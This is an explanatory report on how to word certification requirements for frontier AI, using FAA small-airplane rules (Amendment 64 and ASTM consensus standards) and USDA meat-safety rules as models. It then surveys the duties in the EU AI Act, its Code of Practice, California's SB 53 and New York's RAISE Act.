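# Prescriptive and performance-based certification for frontier AI systems: lessons from small aircraft and unleaded aviation fuel

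## What certification is and the three ways to write a safety requirement

Certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or a body it recognises, that a product meets stated requirements. Governments rely on it mostly where a failure can kill people and buyers cannot practically check the product themselves, as with aircraft, medical devices and lifts. The maker must produce the evidence, and usually may not sell or operate the product until it is certified.

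Aviation has one of the most developed certification systems. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs it for everything from airliners to two-seat trainers. General aviation is civil flying outside the airlines and other commercial carriers, including private trips, flight training, and business travel. The FAA has tried more than one way of writing rules for general aviation. In 2016, it replaced its detailed design rules for small airplanes with statements of the results a design must achieve.

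The same drafting problem is harder for frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines them by comparison with the most advanced systems in existence, so the set of systems that qualify keeps changing, as do the methods developers use to build and safeguard them. A regulator that wrote today's methods into a certificate might be certifying the wrong thing within a year, but if it required only that systems "be safe", it would have very little to check. It needs a way to hold developers to limits on risk without requiring a particular design.

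### What an aircraft certificate does

The central document in aviation is the type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller, including its operating limitations. The applicant is normally the manufacturer. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the applicant must show that the design complies with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and provide a statement certifying that it has complied. GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020), a review by Congress's auditors, explains that staff in the FAA's certification offices then decide whether they agree.

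Before it issues the certificate, the FAA must find that the design meets the airworthiness requirements, or that other factors make up for any shortfall and give an equivalent level of safety. An applicant can therefore use other safety measures in place of a requirement that does not suit the design. For an aircraft, the FAA must also find, under the Code of Federal Regulations, that no feature makes the design unsafe for its category, so a design can meet every written requirement and still fail.

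The holder of a type certificate can seek approval to manufacture the design and obtain airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. Later changes to the design need further approval, which for anyone other than the original maker is a supplemental type certificate (STC). A type certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date. When a defect is discovered in service, the FAA more often leaves the certificate in place and issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict the aircraft.

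Anyone designing a certificate for AI models would also have to decide who applies, what the regulator must find, which changes to a model require a new finding, and what happens when a fault appears after release. But they would first have to make the hardest choice, which is how to word the requirements.

### One hazard, three rules

Writers on regulation long treated the wording of a safety requirement as a choice between telling firms what to do and telling them what to achieve. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) added a third option in *Management-Based Regulation*, the paper that gave it its name. They sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. It can set rules for a firm's planning, its actions, or the outputs of those actions, some of which harm or protect the public.

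A prescriptive requirement, which Coglianese and Lazer call "technology-based", applies at the acting stage and fixes how a firm must design, build or test a product. A performance-based requirement applies to the output and sets the result that a product must achieve, but leaves the method open. A management-based requirement applies at the planning stage and requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan for them and follow the plan. Some management-based laws omit the last step. For example, Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts statute that requires large users of toxic chemicals to write a reduction plan but not to carry it out.

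Safety requirements for cooked meat use all three approaches to control one hazard, *Salmonella*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the US agency that inspects meat and poultry plants, set out most of these requirements in a single rule, *Performance Standards for the Production of Certain Meat and Poultry Products* (1999).

The rule for fully cooked burger patties was prescriptive. It gave a table of permitted combinations of temperature and time: the centre of the patty had to stay at 151 °F for 41 seconds, or at 154 °F for 20, or at 157 °F for 10. At least once an hour the plant had to check a patty from each production line, with a thermometer accurate to within one degree. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the plant's log with the table.

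For fully cooked poultry, FSIS wrote a performance-based requirement instead. The process must achieve a "7-log10 reduction" in *Salmonella*, which means each organism has a one in ten million (10⁷) chance of surviving. If a piece of raw poultry carried a million organisms, the expected number of survivors would be 10⁶ × 10⁻⁷, or 0.1. Industry commenters thought a 5-log10 reduction was enough, which would leave an expected ten survivors on the same piece. FSIS chose its figure by making a pessimistic estimate of contamination from national surveys of raw meat and calculating the reduction needed to make even that product safe. The estimate was higher for poultry than for beef, so FSIS set a slightly lower target for roast beef, a 6.5-log10 reduction. A plant may use a different figure if it can show an equivalent probability that no live *Salmonella* remain. It may also divide the reduction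 between treatments, such as an antimicrobial spray followed by heat, if it confirms their combined effect. This standard was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, under *Requirements for the production of fully cooked poultry products*.

The management-based version is called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), and the Department of Agriculture, FSIS's parent department, imposed it on meat and poultry plants in 1996. Each plant reviews its own process from the loading dock onwards and lists what could go wrong at each stage. It identifies the points where it can control a hazard, sets a limit for each, and writes down how it will monitor the limit and respond to a breach. FSIS does not approve the plan in advance, as Coglianese and Lazer note, but its inspectors can read the plan and the records, take samples, and find the plant in violation if the plan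 is inadequate.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right type of rule depends on how cheaply the government can measure the outcome and how similar firms are to one another and over time. If measurement is cheap, a performance-based rule is workable and usually costs firms less, because they can look for the cheapest method. If firms use similar and stable technology, the regulator can find a good method once and require it of everyone. The case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds, since the firm then knows far more about its own risks than the regulator can. Coglianese and Lazer describe the benefits of these rules as potential. A firm that knows more about its risks may not want to spend money reducing them, and the regulator still has to find a way to make sure the firm carries out its plan.

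### The same exercise for a biological weapon

One of the dangers that most concerns people who work on frontier AI is that a model might help someone without specialist training to make a biological weapon. A regulator could write a requirement against it in any of the three forms. The wording below is invented for illustration:

- Prescriptive: the developer must remove a listed set of virology texts from the training data, train the model by a named method to refuse questions about listed pathogens, and run a specified filter on every conversation.
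- Performance-based: with the safeguards switched on, novices who use the model must do no better than a stated margin above novices who have only the internet, on a set of tasks that stand in for making a biological agent.
- Management-based: the developer must analyse how its model could help someone make a biological weapon, decide in advance which level of capability calls for which safeguards, put those safeguards in place, and revise the analysis whenever the model changes materially.

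The prescriptive clause is the easiest to enforce, but it will probably become outdated first. Removing texts from the training data helps less once a model can search the web for them, and a developer with a better safeguard would still have to run the specified filter.

The performance-based clause would still apply if the method changed completely. But it depends on a capability evaluation, a test of whether an AI model can do something dangerous or important, and this is harder to test than the safety of cooked poultry. A laboratory can put a known quantity of *Salmonella* on a chicken breast, cook it and count what is left, but nobody can run the real version of the weapons test, so evaluators have to use proxy tasks. Someone also has to choose the margin without anything like FSIS's contamination surveys to work from.

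The management-based clause is the easiest of the three for a regulator to draft, but it leaves the most work for later, when an official has to judge whether the developer's analysis is good enough. The regulator can make that judgement possible by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the earlier analysis to AI and firmly favor management-based requirements, because general-purpose models have too many uses, and change too quickly, for either a fixed design standard or a uniform performance test to cover their risks. They accept that an AI-assisted braking system in a car could face the same test as any other brakes, because the task is narrow and well defined. This reasoning may apply more widely than they suggest. Their argument is weaker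 against a requirement aimed at one named hazard, which a regulator can at least try to measure, than against a single standard for everything a model might do.

### Mixed rules and loose labels

Real rules usually combine these types. The poultry standard leaves the method open but requires a cooking step. FSIS also expected plants to build the numerical targets into their HACCP plans, and wrote of the plans and targets that "neither is sufficient by itself." Plants use the plans to control their own processes, and inspectors use the targets to hold plants to a standard. A rule about outcomes backed up both. If FSIS found live pathogens of concern in a ready-to-eat product, it would treat the product as adulterated, even if the plant had followed its procedures.

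In high-hazard industries, regulators that require safety management systems also tend to set rules on specific sources of risk, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. Coglianese and Crum allow for such combinations in AI too. In their example, a user asks a chatbot for instructions on self-harm. A regulation might dictate the response, such as details of a crisis hotline, while a general duty to manage risk would cover any risks that nobody had thought to list.

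Inconsistent labels cause more confusion than mixing the types of rule does. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* lists "performance-based regulation" as a common label both for rules that set a measurable output and for duties to run a management system. The same chapter classes "goal-based" and "safety case" regulation as management rules. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) rightly treats the wider use of the performance label as a mistake. Calling a law "performance-based" when it only requires a developer to write a risk plan wrongly suggests that the developer has committed to a particular level of safety.

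Schuett and colleagues place AI requirements on a spectrum from high-level principles, such as that systems should be safe and secure, to specific rules, such as that developers must evaluate dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. This spectrum measures how precise a requirement is, not whether it governs results or methods. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) illustrates the difference with an example from railways. A regulator can require that plants beside the track not become a fire hazard or block the view, or that they stay at least three feet from the track. Both requirements specify a result and let the railway choose between mowing and spraying, but an inspector can check only the second with a tape measure. "Safe and secure" is likewise a performance-based requirement in its loosest form, so moving from principles towards rules need not mean prescribing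 designs.

### Where the detail goes

When a requirement leaves the method open, the applicant must still prove that its method works. In aviation, applicants do this through a means of compliance, which is a detailed design standard or method for showing that a requirement has been met. According to GAO's account of the small-airplane rules, an applicant can propose its own means of compliance or use a consensus standard that the FAA has already accepted. A consensus standard is a technical specification agreed by a standards body that includes makers, users and regulators. For small airplanes, that body is ASTM International. In either case, FAA staff must satisfy themselves that the method achieves the requirement's safety purpose.

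FSIS did much the same with its old cooking instructions. It moved the ones for beef and poultry from the regulations into guidance, called "safe harbors", so that a plant that followed them exactly could count on meeting the new standard. For uncured poultry, the guidance gave a single temperature, 160 °F, according to *Time-Temperature Tables for Cooking Ready-to-Eat Poultry Products*. This helped small firms. FSIS judged that a purely statistical proof of safety would require research beyond the capability of most plants, and participants in the workshop that Coglianese and Nash report pointed out that some firms would rather be told what to do.

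Under a performance-based rule, the prescriptive detail moves into documents that an agency can add to or replace without rewriting the law. An applicant with a better idea can decline to use them.

The reason to go to this trouble is to avoid lock-in, the persistence of an early design or method because rules, approvals or installed equipment make a change costly. Coglianese and Lazer describe how lock-in starts in pollution control. A firm required to buy a particular device to clean up its emissions comes to rely on it, and neglects process changes that would have produced less pollution in the first place. The firm also loses the incentive to look for a better device, because the regulator would give it no credit for one.

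Removing the prescribed method from the regulation solves only part of this problem. Coglianese and Nash give the example of a nuclear plant that must meet an overall level of safety but must prove it with a computer model built to the regulator's detailed specification. The plant is then limited roughly to methods the model can represent. Similarly, if the only accepted test of whether an AI system could help with a biological weapon consisted of typed questions to a chatbot, a developer whose model ran laboratory software on its own might pass without anyone having examined that ability.

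## How US small-airplane rules separated the requirement from the method

Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations covers small airplanes, those that carry up to 19 passengers and weigh no more than 19,000 pounds at takeoff. In 2016, Amendment 64 changed Part 23 from design rules to required results.

### What a novel design cost under the old rules

The old Part 23 sorted airplanes by weight, number of passengers and type of engine. This worked while light airplanes were simple. When manufacturers began to build light airplanes that were fast and complex, the FAA added stricter requirements for them, often taken from Part 25, its rules for airliners. The FAA (2016) acknowledged in the final rule that created Amendment 64 that some of these additions also applied to slow, simple airplanes.

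The rules might not fit an unusual design, and GAO describes three ways to handle this. If the regulations had no adequate standard for a product's novel feature, the FAA could write a special condition, a set of extra requirements for that product. An applicant could also petition for an exemption from an existing requirement. Finally, the FAA could accept other safety measures in place of a rule, through a finding of equivalent safety.

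Electric propulsion shows why these workarounds became common. The old rules were written for piston or turbine engines, and an electric motor with a battery has different parts and fails in different ways. The FAA could certify such an airplane only after it and the applicant worked out which requirements made no sense for the design and what should replace them. They often did this through issue papers, which are formal documents that track a technical or legal question until it is settled.

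All this took time, and an applicant could not know in advance what the FAA would ask for. A committee that advised the FAA on the reform reported a prevailing view in the industry that the only way to reduce the business risk of certification was to avoid novel designs and test methods. It also called prescriptive requirements a major barrier to fitting safety improvements to airplanes already in service. Manufacturers and their trade associations sat on this committee and stood to gain from cheaper certification, so its account is not neutral. But the FAA, which had to process the workarounds, agreed that they were slow and costly.

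### Nine years from study to rule

The FAA and industry reviewed Part 23 from 2008 to 2009. The reviewers recommended that the FAA sort airplanes by performance and complexity, write general requirements, and leave the means of compliance to industry consensus standards. At public meetings in 2010, most people supported these ideas, and some asked the FAA to do more for simple, entry-level airplanes.

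In 2011, the FAA set up the advisory committee, which included foreign regulators as well as US and international manufacturers. The committee published its recommendations in 2013. That November, Congress passed the Small Airplane Revitalization Act, which required the FAA to replace the prescriptive rules with performance-based ones. The Act also required the FAA to use consensus standards to clarify how particular designs could meet the new objectives.

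The FAA published a proposal in March 2016 and received 692 comments, most of them favorable. It issued the final rule on December 30, 2016, but didn't put it into effect until August 30, 2017, to give FAA and industry engineers time to train for the new system. The first reviews still ran into delays.

### One requirement, before and after

According to GAO, the FAA condensed 32 regulations on the design and placement of instruments and equipment into one, section 23.2610. That section requires, in general terms, that instrument markings be conspicuous and clearly show what they are for.

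A rule about autopilots shows more fully where the old detail went. *Practical application of a CFR Part 23 amendment 23-64 Certification Basis* (2025), a Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand presentation for engineers who approve designs, traces the rule from the old regulation to the new one and then to the industry standard.

The old autopilot rule, section 23.1329, had eight paragraphs. Pilots had to be able to disengage the autopilot quickly, or one pilot had to be able to overpower it. If the manufacturer chose quick disengagement, it had to put the release on the control wheel, on the side opposite the throttles, or on the control stick, and the pilot had to be able to reach and use it without moving a hand from its normal position. Other paragraphs covered which way the autopilot's controls moved, how its current mode was displayed, and the effects of a malfunction.

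Amendment 64 has no section on autopilots. The closest requirement is section 23.2300, which covers flight controls in general. The applicant must design them to "operate easily, smoothly, and positively enough to allow proper performance of their functions" and to "protect against likely hazards." Two other sections, on how equipment is installed and the information it gives the crew, also apply. None of the three sections specifies where the release must be.

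That detail is now in F3232, an ASTM International standard for flight controls that the FAA has accepted as a means of compliance. Its autopilot section repeats the old regulation almost word for word, including the position of the release, so the engineer's task has hardly changed for a conventional airplane.

The change matters more for an unconventional cockpit, such as one with neither a wheel nor a stick. Under the old rule, the manufacturer would probably have needed an exemption or a finding of equivalent safety to put the release anywhere else. Under Amendment 64, the position of the release is part of one accepted method, and the manufacturer can propose another.

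Some commenters thought the proposed wording was too loose. NATCA, the air traffic controllers' union, called it too "stripped down" for people without experience. The FAA replied that tighter wording was unnecessary because the new sections had the same safety objectives as the old ones. It published a table matching old sections to new, and said engineers could use the comparison as a guide to how much risk each section allowed. Broad wording was workable for the FAA because it had decades of detailed rules to interpret it by. A regulator that wrote equally broad requirements for frontier AI would have no such rules to consult and would have to define acceptable risk some other way.

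### An application under Amendment 64

The manufacturer with the unusual cockpit would first agree with the FAA on the certification basis, the list of regulations its airplane must meet. For a new design under Amendment 64, these are mostly safety objectives.

The manufacturer would then choose a means of compliance for each item on the list. Section 23.2010 requires it to use a means that the FAA has accepted. It can use accepted consensus standards or propose its own means. According to the FAA's *Part 23 Amendment 23-64 Implementation Procedures Guide* (2022), it can also use the text of an earlier version of Part 23, and it can combine all three. Our manufacturer might use ASTM standards for the wings and cabin, and write its own requirement for the autopilot release.

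That requirement would have to be specific. The guide calls these documents "detailed design standards" and says they should be about as detailed as the regulations they replace. The manufacturer would have to state where the autopilot release goes, how it works and what happens if it fails, in terms an engineer could check, rather than just promise that pilots will be able to disengage the autopilot safely.

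Next, the FAA decides whether to accept the proposal. It has little left to decide if the manufacturer picked a standard from the accepted list and that standard suits the design. A new proposal goes through an issue paper, and the FAA's standards specialists take part so that its regional offices reach the same answers. The manufacturer then gathers all the accepted standards for the project in one document.

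Once this is done, the manufacturer shows that the airplane complies, using much the same evidence as before, including analysis, inspections, ground tests and flight tests. But it now has to track its results against the detailed standards, because an objective such as protection against likely hazards is too general to test directly. The FAA's engineers check the evidence, or the FAA delegates the task to a designee, a qualified person outside the agency authorised to make compliance findings. When the method is new, the FAA may let the designee only recommend a finding.

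If the airplane passes, the FAA issues the type certificate. The certificate's data sheet refers to a non-proprietary summary of the detailed standards the design met. Anyone who later wants to modify the airplane can see at least part of what the original approval relied on.

For a novel feature, this still involves an issue paper and a case-by-case judgement, much like the old special condition. The FAA conceded that its first review of a new method would need as much care as before, but it expected to save time on later applications because it could accept the same method again without repeating the formal process. Other firms may not benefit from this, because a manufacturer can keep its own means of compliance confidential, and a competitor with a similar design may then have to develop another.

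### How a standard becomes acceptable

ASTM's Committee F44 writes the consensus standards for small airplanes. Its members include the FAA, foreign regulators, manufacturers, industry groups and independent experts. ASTM provides the forum and publishes the standards, but it has no staff who write Part 23 standards, as the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand points out. Volunteers from industry and government do the technical work. They draft each standard in subcommittees and vote on it. Under ASTM policy, they must vote again within five years to reapprove, revise or withdraw it.

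ASTM standard F3264 is an index to the others, listing which ones an applicant can use for each section of Part 23. The entry for flight controls, for example, includes F3232, which contains the autopilot provisions. The number after the hyphen gives the year, so F3264-17 is the 2017 edition.

The FAA accepts a new edition of an ASTM standard only after its staff review the text and announce their decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The first announcement, the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018), listed 63 means of compliance drawn from 30 ASTM standards. The FAA accepted 46 of them as published and changed the other 17. It also warned applicants that the standards, unlike the old regulations, had no provision for a powered trim system that runs out of control. Trim holds an airplane steady without constant pressure on the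 controls. Applicants with such a system had to add something to cover this failure, and the FAA suggested the old rule.

The FAA has since updated its list several times. It reviewed 35 standards for *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2020) and published two more notices, both titled *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2024, 2025). The latest took effect on November 18, 2026, and covers F3264-25, the 2025 edition. The accompanying *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026) lists 50 standards. The FAA accepted 32 with no change except to replace "shall" with "must", altered 16, and withheld general acceptance from two.

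Some of the FAA's changes are large. It rewrote much of the standard for installing rechargeable lithium batteries, and now asks for a video of one of the overheating tests. It also rejected many of the committee's tables showing which airplanes each requirement applied to, leaving its own staff to decide.

The FAA can withhold acceptance of a committee's revised standard for years, as it did with stalls. A stall occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the airplane may drop or spin. In 2024, the FAA declined to accept every option in the committee's 2021 stall standard and continued to accept the 2016 edition. In 2026, it accepted the 2025 edition, but only after replacing several provisions. Among other changes, it removed a section on systems that arrest an airplane's descent, because it does not count them as a way of meeting the stall requirement.

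The two standards that the FAA held back both concern electric propulsion. In 2024, the FAA attributed this to "inexperience with the standard." In 2026, it still would not accept either for general use, though applicants may propose them for individual projects. The FAA also notes that the whole list is meant for traditional airplanes and that a novel design needs its own evaluation. The shared standards are therefore most complete for familiar technology. Amendment 64 allows an electric airplane without a change in the regulation, but the maker still has to work out much of how to prove it safe.

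The number of standards on the list has grown from 30 to 50 in eight years, so the reform has not reduced the amount of technical detail. But it has let the FAA revise that detail more quickly. The FAA took more than five years to get from its advisory committee to a final rule, whereas it published new lists of standards in May 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. The lists show only one further amendment to Part 23 itself since 2017.

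The FAA still uses the slower route for airliners. In June 2026, it proposed adding to Part 25 a group of cabin and evacuation requirements that it had previously handled through exemptions, special conditions and findings of equivalent safety, according to an aviation trade association notice, NATA's *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026).

The faster route gives outsiders less say in advance. The public can comment on an ordinary regulation, such as Amendment 64, before it becomes law. In 2018, the FAA invited public comments in the same notice that announced its acceptance of the standards. It promised to consider the comments when it next reviewed the standards, but applicants could use the standards in the meantime.

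### One means, but not the only means

The FAA describes each accepted standard as one means of compliance, "but not the only means." *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* (Ryan, 2026), a report on the latest notice, quotes the agency as saying that conformity is "voluntary only."

Abbott Aerospace, commenting on the 2016 proposal, argued that the ASTM standards would in effect become law because they offered the only realistic path to a certificate, and that firms would have to buy them from a private body. The FAA answered that applicants could propose their own methods and that the standards were cheap enough to count as reasonably available. But it also predicted that manufacturers would be reluctant to depart from internationally accepted standards unless they had something new to certify. A firm with an ordinary design has little reason to spend money proving an alternative.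 The freedom to choose mainly benefits firms whose designs the standards do not fit, which are also the firms that the old rules served worst.

The better answer to Abbott is that the old regulations are still available for free. Air Tractor, which makes agricultural aircraft, had asked the FAA to keep the old Part 23 and put the new rules in a separate part. The FAA refused, saying that two overlapping sets of rules would cause confusion, but it agreed to accept the old text as a means of complying with the new rules. A manufacturer updating an existing model can still rely on its similarity to the earlier version, and a firm that prefers detailed instructions can follow the old ones, much as small meat plants could follow FSIS's old cooking tables.

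The FAA guide requires applicants who use the old text to correct its known errors, and it excludes novel designs for which that text is inadequate. For jets, an applicant can use Amendment 63, the last prescriptive version, but not Amendment 61, which predates some of the requirements for high-performance jets. The old rules are also no longer enough for the risks on which Amendment 64 raised the level of safety.

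### Where the requirements are stricter

Amendment 64 replaced the old divisions by weight and engine type with four certification levels, which rise with the number of passengers, and two performance levels based on speed. The FAA applies what it calls a "safety continuum", weighing the level of safety it requires against the burden of achieving it and requiring more where more people are at risk.

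The levels affect the detailed standards too. The FAA allows some simplified calculations of the loads on an airplane's structure only for slow airplanes at the two lowest levels. In a standard on how an airplane's systems affect its structure, the FAA replaced the committee's phrase "extremely improbable" with a probability of 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million, for the first three levels. For the fourth level, which covers the largest airplanes, it set a probability of 10⁻⁹, which is ten times as demanding.

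Any such threshold gives applicants a reason to stay just below it. NATCA warned that manufacturers might limit seats to qualify for an easier level. The FAA accepted that this could happen under any system of levels, but thought that fewer seats would make the airplane less useful and less profitable. That deterrent depends on customers paying for what the threshold measures. An AI law would have little such deterrent if it set its levels by a quantity that developers could reduce without making their models less useful.

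For most hazards, the FAA aimed to keep the level of safety that the old rules had provided, but it raised the level for two. One was loss of control, in which a pilot accidentally stalls or otherwise departs from controlled flight. Under section 23.2150, a single-engine airplane not certified for aerobatics "must not have a tendency to inadvertently depart controlled flight." The section does not prescribe a method. A manufacturer could reshape the wing or fit a device that pushes the nose down before a stall, as long as it can show that the airplane meets the requirement.

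The other was icing, particularly from supercooled large drops, which are water drops that stay liquid below freezing and can turn to ice when they hit an airplane. A manufacturer that wants its airplane approved to fly in these conditions must show that it can do so safely. If the manufacturer chooses to prohibit such flights instead, it must provide a way to detect the conditions and show that the airplane can avoid or escape them.

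The FAA expected most of the reform's economic benefit to come from these additions. It forecast total benefits of $27.8 million against costs of $3.9 million, in 2015 dollars. Of the benefits, $17.9 million would come from improved safety, which the FAA linked to the stricter requirements on two known hazards, stalls and icing. The other $9.9 million would come from cheaper certification, because manufacturers could choose their own methods of meeting the requirements.

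## What current and proposed AI laws fix and what they leave open

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction certifies frontier AI models. Laws in force in the European Union and California require developers to manage and report on risk, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. None of these laws requires an official finding that a model is safe enough before its developer can release it. China comes closer, because many public-facing AI services there must complete a security assessment and register with the government. But the registration covers the service rather than the underlying model, and much of the assessment concerns prohibited content rather than the dangers specific to frontier models.

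US federal policy is harder to classify. On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence for publicly distributing a model from the AI company Anthropic, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has since quoted the disclaimer against the administration, arguing that this and other steps amount to a licensing system in practice.

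That may fairly describe the power the government has used. But certification also needs stated requirements, so that applicants know what they have to meet. In August, senators urged the administration to work with Congress on a public framework that would let companies "understand the rules of the road" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

### The duties by type

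The EU's rules are in its AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply with the Act. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In Congress, the main proposals are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which has become law. The table sorts the main duties in these laws and proposals, using the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act.

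| Instrument | Duty | Type of requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Management-based | How much risk may remain |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols | Prescriptive about the activity | Which protocols |
| EU AI Act | Protect the model with adequate cybersecurity | Performance-based, loosely worded | What counts as adequate |
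| EU Code of Practice | Define acceptable risk in advance and test against it | Management-based | Where to draw the line |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Management-based | The thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | Prescriptive about conduct | Little |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and follow it | Management-based | Most safeguards |
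| FRONTIER Act | For the largest developers, undergo an outside assessment of whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Performance-based, loosely worded | How to measure either side |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Depends on the standard for approval | How a developer earns approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Meet safety standards set by the government | Depends on the standards | The standards themselves |
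| SAFE AI Act | Keep within limits on capability growth or development inputs, if ordered | Performance-based for capabilities, prescriptive for inputs | The limits |

Most of the duties in the three enacted laws are management-based. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this approach, in which developers write, publish and carry out their own safety frameworks. Coglianese and Crum recommend roughly the same approach. The firmest prescriptive duties are about reporting. They specify what a developer must do after something goes wrong and have almost no effect on how it builds a model.

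### The EU's duties and its Code

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause serious, large-scale harm across the EU. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires these providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its hardware.

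The cybersecurity duty requires a result, but an inspector can measure "adequate" no more easily than "safe and secure". The duty to mitigate systemic risk has the same gap, because a developer must reduce the risk but the Act does not specify by how much. The evaluation duty is more specific about what the developer must do, but it refers to the state of the art, so developers are not tied to the tests of 2024, when the EU adopted the Act.

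Much of the missing detail is in the Code of Practice. The European Commission published it in three chapters on July 10, 2025, according to SAIG, and the Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs agrees to set out in advance which levels of risk it would accept, largely in terms of what the model can do, to test the model against those levels, and not to proceed if the risk is too high. It must consider four named dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.

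The signatory sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report that describes the model and explains why the signatory thinks the risk is acceptable. The report is much like a safety case, but the AI Office does not have to approve it before the model is released, just as FSIS does not approve a meat plant's HACCP plan before the plant starts work.

Parts of the Code are much more precise. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The Code also lists security measures for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This substitution rule is the part of the EU rules that works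 most like Part 23.

### "Alternative adequate means of compliance"

A company does not have to sign the Code. Under Article 55(2), in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that Article 53(4) gives the same choice for the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely.

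A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties to the extent that the standard covers them. The standards are running late, so for now companies can in practice choose only between the Code and a method of their own.

In 2025, Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI therefore had to find its own way to meet the documentation and copyright duties, and Meta had to do the same for any duties that applied to its models.

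The clause closely resembles the FAA's position that an accepted standard is one means of compliance but not the only one. Companies also face similar pressure to conform. The Commission has warned those that don't sign the Code to expect more requests for information and model access, which gives even a company with a good alternative a reason to sign.

The main difference is timing. A small-airplane manufacturer cannot get a type certificate until the FAA has accepted its method and found that the design complies. Article 55 sets no deadline for the Commission to assess an alternative, and the developer can release its model in the meantime. A manufacturer loses time and money if the FAA rejects its method, but an AI model may already have millions of users when the Commission rejects its developer's method. The Commission can then order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model,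 and SAIG puts the maximum fine at 3% of global annual turnover.

A developer that uses an alternative to the Code also has less to prove than an aircraft manufacturer. The FAA can judge a new stall-prevention device against a stated result, but the central EU duty is to assess and mitigate risk. A developer can meet that duty by showing that it has another sound way of managing risk, without showing that its model reaches a particular level of safety. SAIG describes the test as whether the alternative is "equally adequate", which would mean measuring it against the Code, but the Act requires only that it be adequate. The Commission will probably compare alternatives with the Code anyway, because it has little else to compare them with.

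### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The framework covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it secures the model's weights, and how it uses outside assessors.

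The developer must also follow its own framework. This makes SB 53 stronger than the Massachusetts toxics law, which required companies to write a plan but not to carry it out. But California lets developers choose the thresholds, so a developer could comply by setting a very high one and adhering to it. It could also raise the threshold later, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

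The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This requirement was performance-based, but the bill gave no way to measure the risk. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

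She objected to the whole bill, but her objection applies well to this clause. Lawmakers could have responded by defining an unreasonable risk, but the amendments that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 dropped the prohibition instead. They also replaced much of the bill with text similar to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York now regulates developers' plans and disclosures but sets no general limit on how dangerous a released model may be.

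The RAISE Act differs from SB 53 in who can add detail to its requirements. It gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement powers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, so the department could make the duties more specific without a new statute. An office within the department can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A developer could then follow one set of reporting rules for the state and federal governments.

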